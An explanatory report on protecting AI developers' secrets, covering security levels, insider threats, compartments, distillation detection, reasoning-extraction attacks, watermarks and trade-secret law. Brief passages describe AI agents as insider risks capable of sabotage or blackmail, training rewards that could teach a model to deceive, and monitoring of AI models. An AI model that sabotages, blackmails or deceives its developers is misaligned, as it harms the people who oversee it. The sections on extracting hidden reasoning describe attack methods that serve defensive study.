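A distiller sees only the answers a model gives to customers. A developer has to control its own staff, documents and machines to keep the methods behind those answers secret, but strict controls hinder research. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) in RAND's 2024 report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for algorithmic insights. Each level should stop attackers of the grade with the same number.

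| Level | Should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, encrypted disks, software that watches computers and networks for intruders |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Need-to-know sharing, access by job role, company-managed phones and laptops, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, an insider-threat programme, data-loss prevention, no personal devices or USB drives |
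| ISL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access, canary traps, travel approval |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Isolated facilities, government-style clearance, staff confined to one compartment, no remote work, travel bans for some roles |

A company at ISL3 has all the measures of ISL1 and ISL2, and the corresponding measures for weights. A company can still protect one asset more strongly than the other. If it expects thieves to target its weights, it might choose WSL4 for them and ISL2 for its methods. Protecting methods very strongly but weights weakly would make less sense, because stolen weights reveal some of the methods.

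The levels are expert judgements about what would be enough, and nobody has tested them against real attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compared the experts' ratings of each attacker's capability with their ratings of the defences' strength, and adjusted the levels where the two didn't match. Even so, they say only that someone could "plausibly" claim that ISL5 stops most of the attacks it is meant to stop.

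### One question at five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with one request at an invented company. Dr Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the mix of data affects the efficiency of a secret training recipe. With no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.

At ISL1 the chat system is encrypted and keeps logs, but any employee who can log in can still open the recipe. Research goes on much as before, but the main risk remains because a thief who takes over any one employee's account can read every team's secrets.

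At ISL2, Chen can't open the other team's files. She asks her manager, who asks the team's leader, who sends a summary of the part she needs. No software enforces this, so it depends on managers resisting the habit of sharing everything.

At ISL3, these habits become formal *compartments*, each with a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. The recipe belongs to ALPINE and Chen is in SUMMIT, so an ALPINE researcher writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The system logs the transfer and, because it is the first between the two compartments, raises an alert. Chen must also work on company devices, lock away her notes and accept limits on copying text and capturing her screen.

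At ISL4, two ALPINE staff must approve the request. The summary carries a mark unique to Chen, and her computer tracks every file she makes from it. She leaves her phone outside the secure area and may have her bag searched on the way out. She also needs approval for foreign travel, and the company reviews any publication that touches on sensitive work. Staff with access to the most sensitive material must report relationships that someone could use to pressure them.

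At ISL5 Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who aren't cleared to read the technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and someone hands it over on a storage device at an agreed place. Chen does all such work in a shielded facility, and may have to live there or nearby. She may have to wait out a cooling-off period before moving to another compartment. A question that once took a few minutes could now easily take days.

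The summaries are a weak point at every level. If Chen learns from ALPINE's summary that the recipe stops helping when code makes up less than a fifth of the data, she knows something a rival would like to know. A summary with all such facts removed wouldn't answer her question.

### Catching insiders

An *insider-threat programme* combines warning signs that different departments hold. At ISL3, software learns how each employee and automated account normally behaves and flags unusual activity, such as a sudden rise in how many files someone opens. The company also screens people hired for sensitive jobs and randomly checks desks and devices. At ISL4, it compares building-entry records, travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages. Google had much of this information about Linwei Ding but didn't combine it in time.

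Some signs of an insider threat aren't technical. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) reproduces US government guidance that some insider crimes come after a pattern of disgruntled behaviour and conflict with colleagues. It therefore recommends using personnel records and involving lawyers, but warns that using the records raises serious privacy concerns.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the software's low error rate suggests. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and its software flags the thief and 2% of everyone else over a year. Investigators then have 21 people to look into, 20 of them innocent. They can handle that number, but only if they treat an alert as a reason to ask questions rather than as evidence of guilt.

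AI agents with access to confidential work are also insiders. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations using AI in high-stakes settings should treat the models as insider risks, because a model could use its authorised access for sabotage or blackmail.

*Data-loss prevention* software monitors the ways data can leave, such as email, uploads and printers, and blocks or holds back sensitive files. Simple versions are easy to evade by copying the text into a new document, as Ding did. At ISL4 the operating system marks every file derived from a sensitive one, so the copy carries the same restrictions as the original, though a thief can still read the file and remember it.

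*Two-person access* means that no one can open the most sensitive material alone. If ten people can each unlock a file and each has a 1% chance of being a thief, the chance that at least one is a thief is 9.6%. If opening the file takes any two of them, the chance that the ten include at least two thieves is about 0.4%. The guidance in the SL5 standard suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. The rule protects weights better than methods, since both people will know a method once they have read it.

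A *canary trap* is marked false information that reveals who leaked it. Suppose Osier, the invented developer from earlier sections, gives each of the 30 people who understand its secret method a slightly different written version. Five settings with two values each make 32 versions (2⁵), enough for everyone. If one version turns up at a rival, Osier knows whose copy it was.

The false values in a canary trap have to be close enough to the true ones that nobody wastes a training run on them, yet distinctive enough to be recognizable when retold. A source who explains only the general idea doesn't reveal which version they were given, and two sources who compare copies will spot the differences. The trap also works only if the developer sees the stolen version. A rival that uses the recipe quietly may never show it to anyone, so canary traps probably work better against leaks to the press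 than against espionage.

### The arithmetic of compartments

Compartments limit how much any one source can give away. A company might have five secrets and 100 employees, each with a 1% chance of being a source for an outsider. If everyone knows all five secrets, one source could leak them all, and the chance of at least one source is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

If the company divides its staff into five groups of 20 and gives each group one secret, the chance that a particular group contains a source is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. All five secrets leak only if every group contains a source, which has a probability of 0.182⁵, or 0.02%. But the company still has 100 employees, so the chance that at least one secret leaks remains 63%.

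The expected number of leaked secrets falls from 3.2 to 0.9. How much this helps depends on how the secrets relate to each other. If they are five parts of one process and useless separately, compartments protect the company almost completely. If one secret is worth more than the other four combined, the main benefit is that its risk of leaking falls from 63% to 18%. The company would do better to tell that secret to only five people, which cuts the risk to 4.9%.

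A few people with access to everything can undo most of the benefit of compartments. If one senior person in each group has access to all five secrets, the chance that the full set leaks rises from 0.02% to about 5%. Executives are the obvious examples, but system administrators and AI assistants with broad permissions can have the same access.

The 0.02% figure also depends on the risks being independent, meaning that a source in one group doesn't change the chance of finding one in another. Independence might be a reasonable assumption for employees who each decide to steal for their own reasons. But an intelligence service that recruits one source and still lacks four secrets will look for four more sources, so in that case the risks are not independent.

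Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a service targets the company. If it does, each employee has a 10% chance of becoming a source. Otherwise, nobody becomes one. Each employee's overall risk is still 1%, but the results are very different.

| Who knows the secrets | Where the risk comes from | At least one leaks | A particular one leaks | All five leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 employees | Independent thieves | 63% | 63% | 63% |
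| Five groups of 20 | Independent thieves | 63% | 18% | 0.02% |
| All 100 employees | One targeted campaign | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five groups of 20 | One targeted campaign | 10% | 8.8% | 5.2% |

Compartments make the loss of the full set about 3,000 times less likely against independent thieves, but only half as likely against the campaign. Even that overstates the protection, because a real intelligence service would concentrate on the people who know most.

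Compartments make the campaign more expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that at ISL5 an attacker needs a separate operation against each compartment, since the compartments share no staff, network or suppliers. An attacker with $10 million to spend on five compartments has an average of $2 million for each. The added expense might deter the attacker or delay it until some of the secrets are out of date. A company that shares administrators, a cloud provider or a recruitment firm between compartments gives the attacker a way to reach several at once.

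### What secrecy costs

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted strongly agreed on the need for compartments and for security measures aimed at staff. They also largely agreed about what belongs in ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed mainly about the value of shielded rooms and about measures that slow research or make the company a worse place to work. On these latter measures, both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security had drawbacks. They differed over whether protecting the secrets justified those drawbacks, which the report leaves each company to decide.

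The most direct drawback of compartments is slower research. People in separate compartments may repeat each other's failed experiments or miss a connection between their results. The Chinchilla finding, for instance, concerned the balance between a model's size and the amount of training text. A laboratory that kept its architecture and data teams apart, one of the divisions RAND suggests, might have taken longer to notice it.

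Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much these controls slow development. A 10% slowdown would put the developer 3.6 months behind after three years, about half of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average. The controls would still be worth the delay if they stopped a rival from gaining more than 3.6 months through theft, but not if they protected a secret that rivals will work out from the product in a few weeks.

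More worryingly, compartments mean that fewer people can check whether the models are safe. A safety researcher who isn't allowed to see how a colleague rewards a model during training can't point out that the rewards might teach it to deceive. But compartments can also help safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends them to limit opportunities for sabotage by AI models and to stop insiders, including the chief executive, from misusing powerful models.

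A developer could give a small group of safety reviewers access to everything. In the example with five groups, five such reviewers would raise the chance of losing the full set to about 5%, assuming independent risks. Catching a dangerous mistake seems worth the added risk, but the company has to choose to accept it. It can also exempt safety results from the compartments. Anthropic removes sensitive details from its public safety roadmap but shows the complete version to all full-time employees.

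Secrecy also puts pressure on whistleblowers. ISL4 lets a company read employees' messages, review what they publish and trace a document to the person who received it. A canary trap identifies an employee who takes evidence of danger to a regulator as easily as one who sells a recipe to a rival. Managers can also label an embarrassing test result secret.

RAND's ISL2 and all higher levels include protected channels for reporting security concerns. These channels may not reassure someone whose complaint is about the managers who run them. An outside body with the right to receive confidential material would be more reassuring. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with more access than outsiders usually get. It also planned to publish a proposal on government support for these evaluators by 15 December 2026.

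Finally, some researchers won't accept these conditions. Many want to publish, travel to conferences and talk about their work. At ISL5, the most sensitive insights would go only to people cleared under one country's system and would not be routinely shared with foreign staff. Because many of the top AI researchers in the United States come from Chinese universities, an American developer could lose people it can't easily replace.

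Intelligence agencies and defence contractors do recruit scientists on similar terms, and a developer could limit the strictest rules to a few dozen people. If AI systems take over much of the research, fewer people will need to know the secrets. That would make recruitment easier, but the developer would then have to protect secrets from its own models and ensure that models entrusted with secrets don't reveal them.

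### Where developers stood in 2026

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most leading developers may already have many of the ISL1 and ISL2 measures, and that ISL3 is achievable because defence contractors and other regulated businesses already work that way, though they didn't audit any company. RAND's separate study of the government's role found that some companies had made voluntary security commitments, but that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches were concerns.

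Incidents provide some evidence of what developers actually do. When malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026, the company hadn't finished introducing a waiting period before installing new packages, which is close to RAND's ISL3 measure of keeping software at checked versions. If Ding's lawyers were right about how many people could open the stolen files, Google wasn't applying ISL2's need-to-know rule to those files in 2022 and 2023. A reasonable guess is that the leading developers are between ISL2 and ISL3, with stronger protection for their weights. They hide details of their defences for good reasons, so they may be doing better than their public failures suggest.

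Anthropic's published plans show how its commitments have changed. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the original policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model became capable enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

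The standard in Anthropic's May 2025 policy required strong protection of weights against attackers who weren't working for a state. It didn't cover "sophisticated insiders", people who had access to systems that process the weights or could request that access. Critics objected that this could exclude hundreds of people from the threats the company promised to protect against.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause and began separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models can automate AI research or stand in for the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons. Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone, because if careful developers stop while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

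This argument is only partly convincing for theft. A thief who wants any leading model can steal from the least protected company, so one developer's security achieves less if its rivals are careless. But the safety of a method that only Anthropic knows depends on Anthropic's security alone. The level 4 recommendation also concerns stolen or modified weights rather than methods.

In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic says that current measures should leave its weights highly protected against most attackers, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of protection. The company aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. By January 2027 it wants an "eyes on everything" system, which would keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI models. This could catch a thief like Ding much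 sooner. But it would also gather in one place much of the information that compartments are supposed to keep separate, so it would need some of the strongest protection in the company.

### Work towards level 5

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes an attempt to learn how extreme security would affect the company's research. Anthropic planned a very small simulation of isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. In May it postponed the first phase by four and a half months to work on more ordinary improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

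By October it had built prototype environments and was running work in them to see how much they would reduce productivity, though its public update gives no figure. It hadn't focused on physical security. It planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon.

The broadest effort is the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025. That May, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a group of about 40 people. By March 2026, its technical group alone had 100, including security engineers from leading AI developers. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. It thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, but this doesn't mean that they endorse its work or that their companies have adopted it.

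The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published that month covers only measures that take years to prepare. It describes a network with no connection to the outside world. The most powerful models are kept inside this network in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers must be made on encrypted storage devices, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

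Researchers couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program would first have to be tested and digitally signed. Most experiments would therefore happen in the wider isolated network, where the rules on running code are looser.

The rules on staff access look even harder to follow. Every access point to the isolated network must be in a hardened area, where only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may be without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Taken literally, these rules would require a laboratory with hundreds of researchers to give nearly all of them the top clearance or provide many escorts.

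Other parts of the standard depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the surrounding computer or physically tampers with the chips. They say Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still rely on the main processor for some of this protection. The standard also calls for screening all incoming data for hidden attacks, although no one can reliably detect the best ones.

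Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. The Task Force designed level 5 security mainly for a laboratory approaching that capability, but doesn't expect level 5 security to be available until at least a year later.

Data centres have a similar gap. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, existing standards rarely cover signals that leak from equipment, except at sites that handle classified work, and ordinary monitoring may not cope with the volume of data in AI training. The US government has begun to respond with NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft open for comment until 25 September.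 *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes its recommendations as basic.

Many people working on level 5 doubt that companies can reach it alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each extra layer of protection costs a company much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the strongest protection is available if the country needs it. Government help may matter most in vetting. A company can interview an applicant and call their former colleagues, but it can't see an intelligence agency's information about who is trying to recruit the applicant.

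## Protecting a public model: detection, altered outputs and proof of copying

A developer can't keep its model's answers secret, as it can its training notes, because it has to give them to every paying customer. It can try to stop distillers from collecting the answers, make the answers less useful for training, or prove afterwards that a rival trained on them. These aims can conflict. For example, a developer that immediately bans a suspicious account can no longer plant evidence in the answers that account receives.

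Leading developers work on several of these at once. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a mix of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement, and Anthropic says no single safeguard is enough.

### Identity checks and rate limits

Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that don't comply. In February 2026 it also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the three categories distillers had exploited most often.

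These checks work only on people who open accounts. A distiller with a key stolen from a legitimate company uses an account whose owner has already passed the checks. One that buys transcripts from a reseller, as SenseTime reportedly did, doesn't need an account to get them.

Rate limits reduce how much each account can collect. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that a student's abilities depend partly on how many answers the distiller obtains, so these limits should matter. But a distiller can open more accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. To keep up that volume under a cap of 100 a day per account, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts, not many more than the roughly 25,000 it had used that spring. The same cap would interrupt any programmer whose coding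 assistant sends hundreds of requests in an afternoon.

The NSA, CISA and FBI tell providers to watch for heavy use on cheap subscriptions, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit, and volumes typical of a large enterprise. A legitimate start-up could show all three of these signs in the week it launches a product.

### A rare offence among many customers

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers. Its classifier catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 950 distillers and 9,990 honest accounts, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts belong to distillers. If the provider banned them all, it would lose about ten honest customers for every distiller it removed.

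The provider could instead act only when a flagged account also appears to be coordinating with others. If one in 100 wrongly flagged accounts meets this extra condition, the rate of false flags falls to 0.01%.

| Distillers caught | Honest accounts flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
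| 95% | 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 600 | 100 | 86% |

The last row shows that the stricter rule is worth having even if it misses many more distillers, because distillers are so rare here that the false-flag rate matters far more than the share caught.

Anthropic puts its classifiers' false positives below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). The effect on customers depends on whether that is a percentage of accounts or of requests. At 0.1% of accounts, about half the flags in this example would be wrong. If the classifier reassessed each account every week and its errors were independent, about 5% of honest customers would be falsely flagged within a year (1 − 0.999⁵²). At 0.1% of requests, a customer who sends 1,000 a day would have about one wrongly blocked each day. Radar Digital adds that customers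 may have to pay for legitimate requests that the classifiers block.

### Accounts that act together

The improvement to 90% depends on honest customers rarely acting together, but they often do. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send near-identical requests from several accounts.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tests what a provider can learn from customers' questions alone when network and payment data have failed to link the accounts. Its monitor summarises the topics each account asks about and compares them with the previous month's traffic. It then looks for a group of accounts that all differ from that traffic in the same way, and raises an alarm if the group stands out more than the most distinctive groups in past weeks.

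Khilar added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts to real chat logs. In 17 weeks of data that had played no part in the design, three versions of the monitor caught campaigns based on a public set of maths problems in 86 to 100% of weeks. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none in earlier tests. About 2% of weeks without a campaign also produced an alarm. (This is a rate per week rather than per account, so it doesn't belong in the table.)

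The simulated distillers made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, no version of the monitor was usable, and they make up only 0.1% of accounts in the million-account example. The monitor also can't distinguish copying from testing. Ten honest accounts working through a standard maths test set it off about as often as a distiller did.

Such a monitor is more useful for following up a lead. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method recovered 96 to 100% of the full set, though it also had the campaign's size as an input, which made the task easier.

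The timing of requests can also link accounts. If eight copies of a program share 40 accounts in rotation, and each copy waits for one answer before sending the next question, no more than eight accounts are ever busy at once, and the number hardly changes. Among 40 unconnected customers, the number of busy accounts would rise and fall. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) used patterns like this to rank suspect accounts when a fifth of a campaign's accounts were already known. For several kinds of campaign, a randomly chosen campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen honest one 92 to 100% of the time within 20 minutes.

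The lower end of that range would be of little use to a large provider. At 92%, an average of 8% of honest accounts rank above a campaign account, or 80,000 in a million. A legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts also leaves the same timing pattern as a distiller.

A provider can also experiment by slowing a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether the work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, this flagged every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged honest teams with a backup account 82 to 98% of the time.

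Relays may be the hardest campaigns to detect. Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, so each account sent fewer than six a day on average. The requests look ordinary because they came from real users. If a relay's traffic matches other customers' exactly, no test based only on the content of the requests can distinguish it from theirs.

### Where the traffic goes next

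Banning accounts may only shift a campaign to other accounts. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

A campaign can also move to another company. According to Anthropic, when Claude Fable's safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempt to copy the model's hacking skills, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American developer's best model, which they judged less well protected.

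The agencies therefore want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. Anthropic already shares technical indicators, such as the network details of suspicious accounts, with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. Sharing should help most with campaigns that split their traffic between providers so that each sees only part of it. It also means that a customer whom one company wrongly flags could lose access to several.

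Some evidence indicates that the combined defences work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that distillers harvest around 90 to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes an equivalent range for extracted reasoning, "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

This is a large fall, but Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects, so a distiller that got better at hiding would look like one that had stopped. The starting point was also very high. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave 15 million, nearly as many as the combined total for the three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February.

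### Hiding the reasoning

Providers can also make each answer less useful to a distiller, mainly by withholding token probabilities and returning only a summary of the model's reasoning.

Distillers then try to get the model to reveal what the summary leaves out. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI scans what its models send to outside tools and discards the reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

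At those rates a distiller would need about two attempts per success against the older model and 500 against the newer one. But these averages can be misleading if a method that works once keeps working. Anthropic describes a laboratory that tried more than 12,000 approaches on Claude, almost all of which failed, and then used the few successful ones in a larger campaign. A 0.2% success rate over 12,000 approaches would still mean that 24 worked. How quickly the provider notices and blocks the working methods probably matters more than the average success rate.

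It is also unclear how much a distiller loses by having only summaries of the teacher's reasoning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models on reasoning reconstructed from summaries and final answers. These models at first did worse than models trained on the full reasoning, but the gap on harder maths problems almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. The result was similar whether the teacher was an open model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 mini.

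OpenAI found the opposite in coding and defensive security work, where students trained on exact reasoning stayed ahead even after a little reinforcement learning. Both results may be right, because Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, on students with at most 3 billion weights, while OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning. Even if more reinforcement learning makes up for the detail missing from summaries, a distiller would still have to spend more on chips, which Chinese laboratories have fewer of.

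O'Shei objects that honest customers lose out too, because they pay for the reasoning and need it to see when an automated process is going wrong, ideally before it does something destructive.

### Answers that teach badly

Researchers have also tried to write answers that people can use but that make poor training data. Savani and colleagues proposed an early method in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). A language model normally picks each token according to its probability, p. The method also estimates d, the harm that training on the token would do to a student's performance on some chosen task, and picks tokens in proportion to

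p × e^(λd)

where λ sets how strongly to favour harmful tokens. Take again the teacher that gives "large" a probability of 60% and "big" 35%, which leaves 5% for everything else. If d is 1 for "big" and 0 for the rest, and λ is 1, the weight of "big" rises from 0.35 to 0.95. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 100%, the teacher writes "big" 59% of the time and "large" 37%. A reader would hardly notice, but thousands of such choices could push a student in the wrong direction. The developer doesn't have the rival's model, so it estimates d using a small model of its own.

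Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths of this method on a small maths model. The weakest cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, a loss few customers would accept. The middle one cut it by 30% and the strongest by 86%. All three made the student worse at first. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered answers, and they did better than a model that had skipped distillation. The strongest version did lasting damage to the student, but only because it had made the teacher very bad.

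Later methods try to damage the answers less. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the reasoning after the model has produced it. Student models trained on the rewritten reasoning fell to about 10% accuracy on a broad test of knowledge, close to random guessing, although a version that swapped only 30 tokens had little effect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) mainly changes a few influential passages, so that the reasoning stays coherent and the copier is less likely to notice. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether the reasoning still reads naturally and helps customers, as well as whether the final answer is right.

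Javaheri and colleagues say that all the earlier work they know of measured student models before any reinforcement learning. A serious rival would continue training, so the 10% result may be weak evidence about its final model.

### Altering answers for suspects only

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. An alteration could be as mild as a shorter explanation or as serious as a planted mistake. Altering responses has an advantage over banning, because a banned distiller knows it was detected and can open a new account, while one that doesn't notice the change keeps paying for poor data.

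But the provider will also alter honest customers' answers. At the 1% false-flag rate from the earlier example, 91% of the accounts receiving altered answers would be innocent, and at the 0.01% rate about 10% would be. Suppose one is an engineer who sends 100 requests a day and normally gets 90 correct answers. If the alteration lowers accuracy by a tenth, the engineer gets nine more wrong answers a day. Unlike a banned customer, who can complain, the engineer has no reason to suspect that the provider is altering the answers.

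Relays make the problem worse. If an American provider had planted mistakes in the answers it sent to Moonshot's accounts, many of those mistakes would have reached people who thought they were using Kimi and had no dealings with the provider.

The distillers this advice targets may also be the best equipped to cope with it. The agencies say that Chinese companies have sophisticated ways of checking answers for countermeasures. A distiller that checks code by running it will discard the bad answers, while an ordinary customer may use them. Customers who know that a provider gives some people worse answers on purpose may also wonder whether a mistake was deliberate.

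Shortening the reasoning shown to suspicious accounts seems defensible, especially if a person reviews the decision and the terms of service mention the practice. Deliberately adding errors to their outputs doesn't seem defensible, because a provider is unlikely to get its rate of false flags low enough to justify it. Anthropic set itself a better standard in February, when it said its countermeasures should not degrade the experience of legitimate customers.

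### Watermarks that survive training

Proving copying requires finding something in the student model that came from the teacher. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to its model's text. In a design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding text determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green" and which are "red" at each step, and the model slightly favours the green ones. Readers can't see this preference, but someone with the key can count the green tokens.

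A student that imitates watermarked text can pick up the same preference. If half the vocabulary is green, unmarked text of n tokens should contain about n/2 green ones. The test measures how far the actual number, g, departs from this:

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

If 5,300 of 10,000 tokens are green, z is 300/50, or 6. An unmarked model would score that high about once in a billion tests. With the same 53% in 1,000 tokens, z is 1.9, which an unmarked model would reach about 3% of the time. A developer that screened 1,000 unrelated models with such a short sample could expect to falsely accuse about 30. The calculation also treats every token as independent, so the tester has to remove repeated phrases first.

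Sander and colleagues tested this on language models in 2024 and called the effect "radioactivity". When they had the student's weights, they could detect watermarked training text with a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000, even when it made up only 5% of the training data. Companies that publish their weights, as Moonshot does, are therefore easier to test than those that offer only an API.

Javaheri and colleagues note that watermarks often break when someone rephrases the text, and further training may weaken what remains. Computer code is one of the things distillers most want, but it often allows only one correct next token, which leaves less room for a watermark. If a distiller uses the teacher only to score attempts by its own model, that model copies none of the teacher's wording and so picks up no watermark.

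Even a clear watermark result may not prove copying, because the student model could have learned the pattern from watermarked answers that other people posted on the web. Using a separate key for each suspected campaign would largely rule this out, since each key's pattern would appear only in answers the provider sent to that campaign's accounts. This resembles a canary trap, except that the marked text is still correct.

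### Fingerprints

A *fingerprint* is a set of questions to which a particular model gives unusual answers. Some fingerprints occur naturally, such as the shared mistakes that Li used to compare models. The developer can use these without altering anything, but two models with a common source can match even if neither copied the other.

Developers can also plant false answers to help identify copies of a model. In 2021 Szyller and colleagues described a system that gives false answers to a small share of each customer's queries, less than 0.5%, and records them. If a rival's model later repeats the false answers, it probably learned from that customer's queries. If a developer checks 50 planted answers, each of which an unrelated model would give 1% of the time, five or more would match by chance in about one test in 7,000.

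Planted answers must be unusual enough to recognise but harmless enough to give to an honest customer, and few answers are both. A distiller that checks its data will also remove many of the planted ones. Fingerprints are more reliable when a thief has taken the model's weights, because a stolen copy starts with all of the original's behaviours, whereas a model trained on the original's outputs learns only some of them.

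*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that watermarks and fingerprints provide evidence after extraction but don't detect it while it is under way. The developer can usually test the student model only after a rival has released it. The evidence may still support sanctions or a lawsuit, but any penalty for the copier then depends on the court or government.

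### What the defences cost a copier

Fast bans probably raise a distiller's costs the most. According to Anthropic figures that Khilar cites, the company's classifiers often ban accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign. If a fraudulent account costs $5 to set up and sends 850 exchanges a day, it would collect 25,500 exchanges in a month, at about 0.02 cents each, but only about 71 in two hours, at about 7 cents each.

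To match Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, a distiller would then need about 2.1 million accounts instead of 6,000, and would spend nearly $11 million on them. A large company could find the money more easily than 2 million plausible identities. Sending requests faster would help, but providers look for new accounts that immediately run at full speed. Identity checks make each replacement account harder to get, so they are much more useful when combined with fast bans.

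Avoiding detection also reduces what a distiller gains. Khilar trained a small model on the material from each simulated campaign. The most easily detected campaign raised the model's score on a maths test by 10.4 percentage points, while the best campaign that escaped every monitor raised it by 4.4. This result comes from one small student model and one test. A relay would avoid much of the loss because it has a steady supply of useful questions from real people.

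Hiding the model's reasoning probably raises a rival's costs less, since the rival can use its own chips to make up for some of what is hidden. Altering answers adds little more to the costs of a rival that checks its data and continues training, and it is the only one of these defences that can leave honest customers with wrong answers they don't know about. A provider with a limited budget should spend it first on finding and closing linked accounts quickly. Watermarks are a sensible addition if they don't noticeably affect the answers, but a rival that doesn't fear being caught can ignore them.

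## Where lawful learning ends and theft begins

American law lets companies learn a great deal from their competitors. The limits come mainly from trade-secret law. *Definitions* (2021), a short section of the United States Code, defines that law's key terms. The same definitions apply to criminal cases like Linwei Ding's and, since 2016, to lawsuits between companies.

A *trade secret* can be almost any technical or business information, including methods, designs and code. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and it must be valuable because competitors don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. It doesn't have to be written down, so a learning rate that a researcher remembers can be a trade secret, just as a training script can.

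The statute doesn't list which measures count as reasonable. Companies usually point to confidentiality agreements, restricted access and monitoring. The jury in the Ding case accepted such measures as reasonable even though they hadn't prevented the theft.

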